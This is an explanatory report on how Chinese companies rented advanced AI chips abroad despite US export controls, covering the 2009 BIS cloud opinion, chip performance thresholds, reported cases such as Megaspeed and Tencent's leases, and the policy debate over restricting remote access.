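# Renting AI chips that cannot be bought: cloud access, export controls and the attempts to close the gap

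## Why could a company rent a chip it was not allowed to buy?

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and some other countries. For several years, those restrictions covered the chips themselves but hardly limited their use over a network. A company in Beijing needed a US government licence to buy Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when the restrictions began, and could expect to be refused. But it could rent H100s by the hour in a data centre in Malaysia, and under the US government's published guidance nobody needed a licence for that.

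The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. In November 2026 it published a rule to restrict some of this renting. (In its documents of late 2026, BIS writes "Super Intelligence (SI)" for AI, following Executive Order 14434.) The gap arose from the combination of BIS's chip controls from 2022 and 2023 and its letter about cloud computing from January 2009, when hardly anyone thought of computing power as a strategic good.

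### Chips, clusters and clouds

An AI accelerator is a processor that does many simple calculations at the same time. Modern AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, so a chip that can do thousands of multiplications at once suits them much better than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed to draw images on screens. The American company Nvidia makes the best-known ones.

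A single accelerator is too slow to be much use for building a large model. Training, the stage in which a model learns from data, means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers. Suppose a training run needs ten million hours of work from a single chip. That chip would take more than 1,100 years, while ten thousand chips that shared the work perfectly would finish in about six weeks. In practice, chips lose some time exchanging intermediate results, so developers put them in one building (or a few) and connect them with very fast networks.

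Such a cluster is expensive to build, and many companies prefer to rent. A cloud provider owns the data centre, keeps it powered and cooled, and sells time on the machines. In the type of service that matters most here, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processors, storage and networking and runs its own software on them. An engineer in Beijing logs in over the internet, uploads programs and data, starts the training run, and downloads the finished model as a file. This arrangement is called remote access, because the customer uses the chips' computing power without receiving the chips. Being 4,000 kilometres from the chips rather than in the next room makes little difference to training a model.

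### What counts as an export

Export law treats renting a chip very differently from buying one. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR apply to items, which can be physical goods, software, or technology, meaning technical know-how such as plans and manuals. A controlled item may need a licence for an export, which sends it out of the United States; a reexport, which sends it from one foreign country to another; or a transfer (in-country), which changes its end use or end user within a single foreign country.

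All three involve an item that moves or changes hands. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that revised the chip controls after their first year, shows how broadly the agency interprets even the last of these, transfer. A commenter had argued that sending a machine to a local repair shop should not count as a transfer. BIS disagreed, reasoning that the repairer puts the machine to a new use, as does a warehouse that merely stores it. But a technician's visit to the machine is not a transfer if the authorised user keeps possession and control of it at its own facility. BIS was not discussing cloud computing in that passage, but a cloud customer never takes possession of the chip, so a test based on possession will tend not to cover cloud access.

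The rules do apply to chips abroad. A foreign-made product can be subject to the EAR if it derives from certain American technology or software, or if more than a set share of its content is American. A sale of accelerators between two Asian companies can therefore need a US licence, even if the chips have never been in the United States.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips. They required licences to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China and Macau, and restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. BIS said it aimed to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance, arguing that models trained on advanced chips could help design weapons of mass destruction and make military decisions faster and more accurate.

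Under the 2022 rules, the need for a licence depended mainly on where the chip was going. A year later, BIS reported two weaknesses. Some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips above them. According to press and other open reports that BIS considered credible, Chinese companies were also buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

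For the first problem BIS adopted a simpler measure of a chip's power, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length puts the different speeds on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and a chip that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800.

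An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure already counts multiplication and addition separately, so it includes the formula's factor of 2. Multiplying it by the bit length, 8, gives about 15,800; National Law Review (2026) lists the chip at 15,832. If a chip gives different results at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. The speed used must be the one for dense matrices, meaning ordinary tables of numbers. BIS ignores the higher speed that manufacturers may also advertise for sparse matrices, where the chip saves time by skipping zeros.

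Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are in the most tightly controlled class, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by the area of the chip. This measure covers smaller data-centre chips, which a buyer could otherwise have bought in larger numbers to reach the same total TPP. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs.

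Restricting more destinations could not solve the second problem, the foreign subsidiaries, because a Chinese company can set up a subsidiary anywhere, including in countries that Washington does not want to restrict. BIS widened the list of destinations from China and Macau to most countries that it groups together over national security, missile proliferation or a US arms embargo. From 17 November 2023 it also required a licence in the rest of the world whenever the sender knew that the chips were destined for a company that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (the EAR's Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran). This report calls such a company a "restricted company".

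The headquarters test therefore depends on who owns the buyer, all the way up the chain. BIS explained in 2023 that it wanted to stop restricted companies from setting up cloud or data servers in other countries and training their models there. Its example was a cloud provider with its headquarters in China and its data centre elsewhere. This described a Chinese owner of chips abroad, not a Chinese customer of somebody else's data centre, a case on which BIS already had a position.

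### The letter of January 2009

In October 2008 a company wrote to BIS asking how the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, which were then fairly new businesses. Grid computing pools the power of many loosely connected machines, and the company treated it and cloud computing alike in its letter. BIS replied with an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how the agency interprets its rules based on the facts it was given.

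The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that supplying computational capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The EAR govern items, and a provider that lets a customer run a program on a distant computer is performing a service. The customer receives the results of the calculation, while the computer stays where it is. If the provider also sends the customer controlled software, or a manual that is not publicly available, the EAR apply to the software or manual but still not to the computing.

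BIS explained that, as a result, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality and did not become the exporter of data the customer produced and sent abroad. The first point mattered more for AI chips later, because a provider could rent out a large cluster without any duty under this part of the law to find out whether a restricted company was using it.

A less noticed part of the letter concerned computers exported from the United States under a licence exception (a standing permission to export without an individual licence). The exception required that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria not use the computers, either in person or remotely. So the EAR already limited remote access in 2009, as a condition of exporting the hardware. BIS decided that the condition did not apply to clouds where a customer might be using several machines at any moment. Its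 reason was practical, since on the facts it had been given, nobody could tell which machines a customer was using.

Under the opinion, an American provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons activities, and "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. Treasury Department sanctions might also forbid the service. BIS warned that different facts could produce different obligations. The letter described customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs" on systems whose operator could not see what they were running, which is quite different from a contract for thousands of accelerators to train one AI model.

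On 13 November 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied its 2009 reasoning to online stores where customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that no software is exported when a foreign user sends data to a server in the United States and gets processed data back, although technology may be. The opinion covered software, not the renting of processors, but lawyers took it as confirmation of the general principle. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Exporting the Cloud* (2014) said that purely cloud-based services were generally free of export regulation, but warned that some common practices of providers could still make the rules apply.

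### Chips in Malaysia, a customer in Beijing

The chip controls and the letter together leave a gap. For example, a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners could order 1,000 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million, for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The 2023 rule did not require a licence for Malaysia, and the buyer is not a restricted company, so the chips would arrive lawfully. A year later, a company in Beijing could rent them all over the internet. The chips would stay in the same building and still belong to the Malaysian company. By the reasoning of the 2009 letter, the Malaysian company would be selling a service, which the EAR do not cover.

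Small changes to the story give very different results:

| What happens, from November 2023 | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A seller ships the chips to a company in Beijing | Yes | Destination test |
| A seller ships them to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes | Headquarters test |
| A seller ships them to a Malaysian-owned data centre | No | Neither test applies |
| The data centre rents them to the company in Beijing | No, on the 2009 reasoning | No item moves or changes hands |

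The second and fourth rows differ in who owns the hardware, but in both, the company in Beijing may end up training the same model on the same number of chips in the same city.

BIS knew about this when it issued the 2023 rule. A commenter had pointed out that Chinese computing work could move to rented machines in other countries, and had asked the agency to clarify its position in light of the 2009 opinion. BIS replied in the rule that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate. It also asked cloud providers how they might recognise a customer that was developing a powerful AI model. Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, writing in Mondaq (2025), took this exchange to mean that the chip controls did not cover rented computing. That seems the natural reading, since an agency seldom asks the public how to regulate something it believes it already regulates. However, BIS now holds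 that the 2023 headquarters test covered some rentals from the start.

The same lawyers wrote that, once BIS had withdrawn a later rule on cloud services, lawfully obtained chips "could be put to any purpose". This is slightly overstated, since there are exceptions for weapons work. For ordinary commercial AI training, it is consistent with the view of the law firm Wiley. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), Wiley states that before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence.

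The restriction on buying has also loosened. Under the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse a licence to ship controlled chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced models, on several conditions, including independent testing in the United States. The seller still needs a licence to supply those chips to a Chinese buyer, and a licence covers a particular transaction that officials have examined. Renting under the 2009 reasoning required no application and had no limit on the number of chips.

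## How have Chinese companies obtained computing power abroad?

Chinese companies rented computing power abroad on a large scale. Until BIS announced its new rule on 16 November 2026, data centres in South-East Asia could legally supply computing power to companies like Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, says that most reported cases in the previous two years went through the region, whether the Chinese company obtained chips or only computing power.

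Much of what the public knows about these deals comes from a few newspaper investigations, which drew on company records and anonymous sources. Several of the companies involved have defended their deals as legal but have been much less willing to name the customer.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

In the simplest arrangement, a Chinese company rents computing power from a large American cloud provider such as Oracle. In another, a company in a third country buys a whole cluster and leases it to a single Chinese customer for several years. Many of these operators are "neoclouds", newer companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators. A Chinese company can also rent through its own subsidiary abroad or through a separate firm that acts as an intermediary.

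| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who operates them | Who uses them | What crosses a border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental from a large US cloud provider | The provider | The provider | The Chinese company | Data and finished models; also the chips, if the data centre is outside the United States |
| Long lease from a third-country operator | The operator | The operator | Usually one Chinese company | The chips, on their way to the operator's country; then data and models |
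| Purchase by an overseas subsidiary | The subsidiary | The subsidiary or a contractor | The Chinese parent | The chips, on their way to the subsidiary's country; then data and models |
| Access through an intermediary | The operator | The operator | The Chinese company, behind the intermediary | The same as in a long lease |
| Smuggling | A buyer in China | A buyer in China | A buyer in China | The chips themselves enter China |

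Deals often combine these arrangements. Tencent's reported deal in Japan, for instance, is a long lease that also involves an intermediary. Some operators own the chips and servers but rent space and electricity in someone else's data centre.

Of the arrangements short of smuggling, the 2023 headquarters test clearly covered only the subsidiary's purchase. A subsidiary that only rented chips was in the same position as any other cloud customer. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that the Commerce Department issued guidance in May 2026 restricting supplies of advanced processors to Chinese companies' Asian subsidiaries. Nvidia then tightened its own controls and cut the number of Asian companies that could buy its AI chips by more than half.

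### When the chips themselves go to China

Smuggling is illegal under the chip controls regardless of how the buyer pays for or uses the hardware. According to a US indictment described in Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026), one group used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummy machines, to hide that the real servers had gone on to China.

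The US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. High prices in China may explain why people take the risk. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, which sells for about $600,000 internationally, fetched $2.8 million in China in the autumn of 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

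Unlike renting, smuggling moves the servers, so an inspector can look for it by checking whether the buyer still has them. Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell, which build its chips into servers, to audit their customers in South-East Asia and verify that they still had the machines, according to a report in The Information cited by Fortune (2025).

### INF Tech and the servers in Jakarta

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. The Wall Street Journal traced how it gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres then sold 32 racks containing them to an Indonesian telecoms company, Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, for about $100 million. According to PC Gamer, Indosat bought the racks only after it had secured INF Tech as a customer. Each rack, a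 GB200 NVL72, holds 72 chips, so the price works out to roughly $43,000 per chip.

Two retellings of the investigation disagree about where the chips went. Tom's Hardware writes that a company in Jakarta operates them and that lawyers consider the arrangement completely legal. PC Gamer writes that they "made their way to China", which would be smuggling. The Tom's Hardware account is much more likely to be right, because it fits the sale to Indosat and because no lawyer would call an unlicensed shipment of Blackwell chips to Shanghai legal.

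The legal argument is the one from the Malaysian example above, with an Indonesian telecoms company as the buyer.

Inspur, a Chinese company, owns a third of Aivres's parent. The US government put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023 over claims that it had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military. But Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres inside the United States, where export controls rarely apply, and Aivres then sold them to Indonesia. Aivres thus supplied a Chinese user with chips that the user could not have bought, and according to the lawyers, every step was legal.

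### What 2,304 chips can train

The computing a cluster can deliver in a given time is a simple product:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

A Blackwell chip does about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful work, after the time lost to exchanging results, waiting for data and repairing faults. Assume 35% utilisation and a run of 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

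2,304 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

INF Tech's cluster would need about eight months to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb gives the same figure. It assumes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

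A more efficient model takes far less computing power to train. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that training required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take about three weeks on the cluster in Jakarta.

The estimate assumes that a single training run uses every chip for the whole period. Utilisation is the least certain number. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its own training, on older chips, so the 35% used here is fairly conservative for a well-run cluster. At 25% the result falls to 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 45% it rises to 1.8 × 10²⁵. Using 8-bit numbers for part of the work, as DeepSeek did, would raise the peak speed. The calculation leaves out failed runs and preliminary experiments, which can use a lot of computing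 power before the final run starts.

INF Tech, a start-up little known outside China, could rent enough computing power for one season to train a model as large as those leading developers were releasing in 2024. This does not show that it trained one. Its stated business is finance and health care, and it may have used the chips for many smaller jobs.

### Tencent in Osaka and Sydney

The Japanese company Datasection used to sell marketing services and now runs AI data centres. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese internet company Tencent was the customer for more than $1.2 billion of Datasection's contracts. The most detailed account of that report is a Russian article, ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*.

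By that account, Datasection signed its first contract in July 2025, for $406 million, with what it called one of the world's largest cloud providers. Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200 chips, a Blackwell model, for a site near Osaka, and the equipment arrived in August. That left $134 million for everything else, including electricity and any profit.

A second contract, worth $800 million, was for a data centre in Sydney that would hold tens of thousands of the newer B300 chips. Datasection put the cost of the first 10,000 at $521 million. The two contracts add up to the newspaper's $1.2 billion. They cover much of Datasection's first 15,000 Blackwell chips, according to the Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech. The length of the commitment is less clear. ServerNews writes that Tencent has most of the first 15,000 chips for three years, but also mentions a five-year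 contract with an option for two more years.

Tencent does not appear in Datasection's accounts. The company's formal results for the year to March 2026 attribute ¥30.5 billion, essentially all of its AI infrastructure revenue, to one Tokyo firm, NauNau Japan. w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* describes NauNau as an intermediary and says Datasection will not name the end customer, citing confidentiality.

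Unnamed people identified Tencent as the user. Barron's, the American financial weekly, also named Tencent, citing a person who had learned of the connection from business dealings, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. When the magazine asked Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, he answered "I don't say yes; I don't say no", as Asianet Newsable reports. The chips, sites, contract values and intermediary are well documented. Tencent is very probably the user, since two publications reached the same answer and the company has had every chance to deny it, but this remains unconfirmed.

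Everyone involved says they obey the law. Datasection goes further and says that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia approved its use of the chips. Datasection can end the contracts if Washington changes the rules, so the parties evidently thought this might happen. The company seemed unworried. It said demand was so high that it would soon find other customers, and that at worst it might have to stop work for a week.

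Nvidia's spokesperson told Barron's that the export rules allow approved firms to run clouds outside controlled countries "by design". In Nvidia's view, winning that business also helps keep American technology in the lead. The spokesperson's description of the rules is fair, but "by design" overstates how much BIS planned, since the agency was still undecided about rented computing when it issued the 2023 rule.

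### ByteDance in Malaysia

ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, planned a considerably larger deployment than INF Tech's. On 12 March 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian firm, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. At 72 chips each, the systems would contain about 36,000 B200s. On the assumptions used for INF Tech's cluster, these chips could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, nearly six times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

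Aolani had already been leasing H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and ByteDance had reportedly made its first payments for the new cluster. ByteDance was also considering a site in Indonesia with more than 7,000 B200s.

Aolani would own and operate the Malaysian cluster, using servers from Aivres, which also supplied Indosat, according to Particle.news, citing the *WSJ*. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, which looks odd for a company that was running about $100 million worth at the time. Tom's Hardware notes that it was not entirely clear who was paying.

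The funding matters because the headquarters test depends on who buys the chips. If an independent company borrows money to buy them and a large customer pays rent in advance, the company is still the buyer. If the customer supplies nearly all the money, decides what to order and uses all the computing power, the company starts to look like the customer's purchasing agent. The reports do not show which case fits Aolani, and the 2023 rule had no clear line between them.

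Aolani says it follows all applicable export rules, and Nvidia says such vetted cloud arrangements comply with them. ByteDance planned to use the cluster for research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide.

That purpose does little to limit where a trained model is used, since its owner can copy the file anywhere. In November 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained to the Commerce Secretary that the department had left this route open. She cited press reports that ByteDance and Alibaba had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

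Moonshot, a Beijing AI company, held talks about renting at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe for inference (running a finished model for its users). According to Tom's Hardware, the talks came after the White House said that Moonshot had accessed Blackwell chips through a facility in Thailand.

### Renting from Oracle

The Information reported in June 2024 that ByteDance was also renting H100s inside the United States from Oracle, an American company. This is the clearest case under the 2009 letter, because the chips never left the country. Even after BIS issued the 2026 rule, Chinese companies could still lease data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

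Oracle supplies ByteDance in Asia too, with several data centres in Malaysia. In the autumn of 2026 the Financial Times reported that Oracle had agreed to lease Tencent about 100,000 advanced chips in several South-East Asian data centres for five years. The contract, worth about $7 billion, would have been Tencent's largest overseas lease. Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026) reports that Tencent was to pay about 30%, or $2.1 billion, in advance.

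Over five years, 100,000 chips supply about 4.4 billion chip-hours, so the price is about $1.60 per chip-hour. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated $2.35 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract. The comparison is rough, because big customers who commit for longer usually pay less and nobody has said publicly which chips Tencent would have received. But it suggests that Tencent was not paying extra for being Chinese.

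On 4 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease after US officials raised concerns. Tencent had also been under pressure in China, where senior officials of Guangdong, its home province, had visited and asked it to support Chinese-made chips. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company nor the White House answered its questions (Reuters, *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026).

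If the report is right, US officials talked Oracle out of a $7 billion contract. They presumably relied on persuasion because they had no clear rule to enforce. BIS now says its 2023 headquarters test already covered some rentals, but that is hard to reconcile with how those involved behaved at the time.

The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had also set its own limit on rentals, telling its cloud partners worldwide that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia gave this instruction verbally and exempted existing leases, and it has neither confirmed nor denied the rule. A Chinese company could still rent a very large cluster if the operator had enough non-Chinese customers, but one group in Singapore told the newspaper that such customers are hard to find outside the United States.

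### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International of Singapore is the largest and least settled case. Investigators have looked at several possible offences, which press reports often fail to distinguish. Renting chips in Malaysia to a company in China was lawful under the 2009 reasoning, but sending chips from Malaysia to China without a licence was a crime. Megaspeed's ownership also matters. If its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Megaspeed was a restricted company, and from November 2023 its suppliers needed licences even for chips that stayed in Malaysia.

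Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. It soon bought $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly through Inspur's US subsidiary, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's summary of a New York Times investigation of October 2025. Bloomberg later counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed had imported through its affiliates up to November 2025. That made it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

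Megaspeed imported equipment worth many thousands of times the cash it held, according to Thairath, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Nobody has publicly explained where the money came from. It could have come from customers' advance payments or a hidden owner. Bloomberg reported that the US government was examining the company's ownership and possible smuggling. Megaspeed denied all the allegations.

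The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely, according to Cherney's Reuters summary of the New York Times investigation. Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, rents space in Malaysian data centres. Malaysia's trade ministry says the company may import its own servers and chips but not export them. Speedmatrix probably operates from a technology park in the southern state of Johor, according to Daily Sabah's *What to know about Megaspeed, blacklisted tech firm with opaque ties*.

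This case also involves a Chinese company's subsidiary. Alibaba owns Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. The arrangement fits the theory that Speedmatrix was renting computing power to Alibaba, but its public description is too vague to prove it.

Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling mainly because, according to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed that it had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold. The extra chips might be in China, but they might also be in storage or in data centres that Megaspeed has not disclosed. Those explanations are plausible because companies in the region were ordering hardware faster than they could find buildings and electricity for it.

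Other evidence is suggestive at best. A 2024 investor presentation in Mandarin mentioned a very large cluster in an unnamed "specific area". Crypto News Navigator reports that investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding advertising jobs near Shanghai for work on restricted Nvidia chips. But people near Shanghai could do such work remotely on machines in Malaysia, so the advertisements are about as consistent with renting chips as with smuggling them. At the time, Malaysia's trade ministry saw no clear evidence of violations.

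**The investigations.** The US government gave its own account in a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments in November 2026. Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring picked up signs of possible chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers visited Megaspeed for an end-use check, to see whether it was using the goods as declared, and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

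Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in the same month, June 2025. The joint statement gives no reason, as Legal 500's law-firm note *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out. Four months later, in October, Nvidia denied to the New York Times that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The denial seems odd given that Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed.

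The newspaper's report made the case public. On 13 October, the Republican senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary, describing it as yet another diversion of American chips to China through shell companies and subsidiaries (Cotton, 2025). Singapore's police confirmed that they too were investigating, for suspected breaches of Singapore's laws.

The Singapore inquiry is instead about whether companies made false declarations when they bought servers, which can be an offence under Singapore law whatever US export rules allow. In November 2026 the Singapore government said that the police did not have enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had made false statements about server purchases. The police did conclude that she had deliberately given false information to play down her role in the company, and gave her a stern warning. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other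 people continue, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*.

Her role matters to the investigators because it bears on who controlled the company. Singapore says she had been its chief executive, chair and one of its main controllers. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms, including Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Apex, to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any item subject to the EAR, and BIS is likely to refuse it. BIS said the companies were acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. The listing is an administrative decision and does not require BIS to prove a crime. The joint statement a week earlier had promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but announced no charges against Megaspeed.

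Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. On 12 November the company said it had hired a US law firm to review its compliance and make a full inventory of its GPUs. If the law firm found that every chip was in Malaysia or Indonesia, that would largely refute the smuggling allegation. But the inventory could not show who had rented the chips or who ultimately owned Megaspeed. Investigators would need to see its customer contracts and trace its money to establish that.

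## Should rented computing power be restricted as tightly as chips?

A company can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns, and it keeps the model when the lease ends. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which the company can store as an ordinary file. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which can be downloaded in less than two hours at one gigabit per second.

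The main reason to restrict rentals less tightly than sales is that a provider can end a customer's access to rented chips. A data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer in Beijing the same day, while the US government has no way to recall chips that have already reached a buyer in Shenzhen.

### The case for equal treatment

Restricting rented computing power as tightly as chips has support from both parties in Congress. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would give BIS explicit power to license remote access. Its lead sponsor, Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls (Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026)). Democrat Jasmine Crockett leads the House bill with him, and Republican David McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden lead the Senate version. The advocacy group FDD Action endorsed the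 bill because it would put cloud access under "the same rules as a physical shipment" (FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026)).

BIS sided with restriction in November 2026, calling its new rule "a logical extension of existing controls", as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. BIS also described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

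Washington restricted the chips to slow down military and surveillance AI, and a model built for those uses works equally well wherever its developer trained it. This is a stronger argument for equally tight limits on rented computing power than consistency, which is weak on its own because governments often regulate goods and services differently.

Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and three co-signatories made this case to Senate leaders in February 2026. Their letter (ARI, 2026) points to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the armed forces draw on technology from civilian companies. It cites a study of thousands of AI-related contracts from China's armed forces by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Close to three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership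 ties. That figure does not account for the value of their work or show that any of them rented foreign chips. But it suggests that a ban covering only known defence contractors would miss many of the companies doing AI-related work for the military.

Supporters also argue that Chinese developers that train on American chips compete with American developers, and may match their models sooner and more cheaply. Tan sets out another argument, that rental weakens the American bargaining position. The United States has suspended some export controls, partly in return for continued access to Chinese rare earths. A licence to buy an older chip is worth less to a Chinese company that can rent a newer one without a licence.

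### The case for lighter treatment

Janet Egan, then at Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, put forward an early version of the other view in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Banks must establish who their customers are, and Egan and Heim suggested that the US government could require the same of companies that rent out large amounts of computing power.

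Two months later, Heim and Egan (2023) applied the idea to export controls in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a reply to the question about cloud providers that BIS had asked in its 2023 rule. They argued that controls on shipped chips have to be blunt, because a government can decide where a chip goes first but has little say afterward over who uses it or for what. Buyers can also combine chips from many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud provider, by contrast, supplies computing power only temporarily. It already measures each customer's use for billing, and it can end the service at any time.

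So Heim and Egan advised BIS against a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They proposed that:

- providers check the identity and ownership of any customer using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model
- US providers refuse that much computing power to companies on the Entity List
- the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on smaller customers, by region, to spot companies splitting up their work to stay under the threshold
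- the United States persuade other countries with large data centres to adopt the same checks.

Heim and Egan calculated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would require at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost about $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. Few companies could afford that, so few would face the checks. The government could extend the restrictions later if models of that size turned out to be dangerous. They expected American developers to build such models first, so officials would see any danger before a Chinese company could rent enough chips to train one.

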